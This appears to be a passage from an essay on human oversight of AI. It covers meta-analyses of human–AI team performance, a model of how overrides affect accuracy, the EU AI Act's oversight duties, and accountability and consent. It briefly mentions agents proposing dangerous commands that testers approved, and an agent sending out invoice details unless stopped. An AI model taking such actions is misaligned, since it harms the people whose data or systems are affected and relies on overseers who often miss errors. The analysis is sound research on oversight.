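The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, which gives the difference in average performance in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Their automated update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI.

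| Humans with AI, compared with | Experiments from 2020 to 2023 | Update of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| Whichever did better alone, humans or AI | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

The second comparison sets a demanding standard because it picks the better performer after the results are known. A hospital deciding beforehand may not know whether its doctors or its AI will do better. But if it knows that the AI is more accurate, it can't use the first comparison as evidence that adding a doctor helps.

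In the 2024 analysis, the outcome depended strongly on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

The type of task also mattered. When choosing between fixed options, people and AI together did 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone. When creating something, such as text or images, they did 0.19 better, though the interval of −0.09 to 0.48 includes zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work the AI can produce the routine parts while the person supplies ideas, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose between the two answers. These results are mildly encouraging for people who edit drafts, and less so for people who approve or reject outputs.

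The 2026 update draws on 420 papers, but only 171 of its 1,955 results include the AI working alone. It associates better outcomes with people and AI handling different parts of the task, but can't show that this division of labour caused the improvement. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The update also includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so it probably has few tests of the newest models.

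Part of the loss may come from how researchers run these experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) points out that people need to learn when to rely on an AI and when to rely on themselves. They can hardly do that if nobody tells them which of their decisions were right.

### How wrong overrides lower accuracy

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people working alone did so with 55%. People who saw the AI's answers reached 69%, well above people alone but below the AI alone.

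The arithmetic is simple if each question has two possible answers and the AI and the person make their mistakes independently. Let a be the AI's accuracy and h the person's. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The AI is right and the person wrong with probability a(1 − h), and the reverse happens with probability h(1 − a). If the person overrides the AI in a random share w of these disagreements, accuracy changes by

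w · [h(1 − a) − a(1 − h)] = w · (h − a)

With the hotel figures, h − a is −18 percentage points. Overriding 22% of the disagreements at random would lower accuracy by four points, the same loss as in the experiment. The AI would be right in 69% of all disagreements, so a person who couldn't tell when it was right would do best never to override it.

In a similar experiment on identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Under the same assumptions, they must have settled about 86% of the disagreements correctly, compared with 61% if they had always kept their own answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

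A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still help by overriding it only where they are right more than half the time. This gets harder as the AI improves. If the reviewer's accuracy stays at 55% and their errors are independent of the AI's, they are right in 31% of disagreements with an AI that is 73% accurate, but in only 6% of disagreements with one that is 95% accurate. Reviewers who know things the AI doesn't will do better than this, because they make their mistakes on different cases. Accuracy also counts every error equally, so a reviewer who lowers it slightly may still be worth having if they prevent a rare disaster.

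People may also override an algorithm for reasons unrelated to the task. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents a mathematical model of a worker who wants to appear skilled. In the model, skilled workers have better information of their own, so they disagree with the algorithm more often. A less skilled worker can imitate them by disagreeing too, even when the algorithm is more likely to be right. A company that judged its reviewers by how often they changed the algorithm's output would strengthen this incentive.

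### What better alignment would mean

These accuracy figures don't show whether intervention makes the result fit what people want. In the mailbox case, that could mean this email cancels the newspaper, as the user wished. It could mean the assistant follows her wishes across many tasks, including those she doesn't check. Or it could mean the result also respects her brother, who reads the newspaper. A correction can achieve the first of these without the other two.

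Some of the studies described earlier come close to measuring one of these. The document recommender that Furby and colleagues describe gives fairly direct evidence of a better fit with users' wishes, since the users were editing their own interests. Yan counted how much overreach people blocked, but used the study's definition of overreach rather than the participants' own.

Gao and colleagues assessed fit across tasks by measuring how much editing their system saved, but only with a simulated user. Researchers have paid less attention in these experiments to effects on other people. In Macar and colleagues' study of job applications, nobody intervened in the model's decisions. Hossain and colleagues tested whether people would stop an agent from sending out invoice details, but they didn't ask anyone whose details were at stake.

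The forecasting experiments and the 2024 meta-analysis measured performance on set tasks, not alignment. Vaccaro and colleagues note that when an AI doesn't share human values, the useful comparison is between humans working with the AI and humans alone, because letting the AI decide alone may be unacceptable. The sense of control that people reported in the Hippo study doesn't measure alignment either.

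A direct test would record what users want before they see any output, because the writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues showed that an assistant can change its users' opinions. Researchers would then randomly choose which users are allowed to intervene. Judges who didn't know which group a result came from could compare it with what the user had wanted, and other people affected by the result could judge it too.

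### The legal assumption that people can oversee

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on human intervention. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises it as requiring developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

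Article 14(4)(b) of the Act also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, known as automation bias. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reproduces this provision and turns it into practical questions for developers, such as whether more than one person reviews each case and whether the interface offers several possible outputs instead of one.

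These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reports that an EU regulation amending the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

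Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), incorrect AI support affected people's judgements of defendants. People also don't always use a working override button. Anthropic's testers could have rejected every dangerous command but approved most of them.

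In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests they can't. If he is right, these policies can do harm as well as fail to help, because an agency might adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected, expecting a reviewer to catch the errors.

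The evidence does not support his conclusion for every task. People identified birds better than the AI did, and better still with its help, and improved displays helped students find faulty steps in mathematics. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the draft Act, concluded more narrowly that human overseers should be used only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the case at hand. Developers would then have to test the reviewers together with the system. The standard they must meet would also be hard to set, since, as *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) notes, there is no agreed measure of "safe enough".

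### Accountability, contestability and consent

Defenders of human review can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) says that it can also promote dignity, legitimacy and accountability, and that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they know a human takes part in the decision. But that trust is warranted only if the human does something useful, and the paper acknowledges that people often oversee algorithms badly.

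Accountability means that someone must explain a decision and answer for it. A reviewer's signature makes it easier to find that person, but it doesn't give them the time or knowledge to judge the case. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, questions the assumption that accountability stays intact as long as a person reviews the output. If a caseworker has one minute to approve a decision, it seems fairer to also hold the manager who set that limit responsible for errors.

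Contestability is the ability of an affected person to challenge a decision. European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, but Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* points out that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of the review. An appeal has an advantage over routine approval because the applicant can supply facts that the system lacked, such as a corrected address or a recent illness. These facts give the reviewer a reason to override the system that a forecaster working only from the system's data does not have.

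Consent is the strongest reason for some approval gates. The mailbox user is entitled to decide whether to end her own subscription, even if the assistant could predict her choice. This reason holds whether or not she catches more errors than she introduces, but only if she knows what she is approving. A reviewer also can't consent for someone else, so a caseworker's approval of a benefit refusal doesn't mean the applicant has agreed to it.
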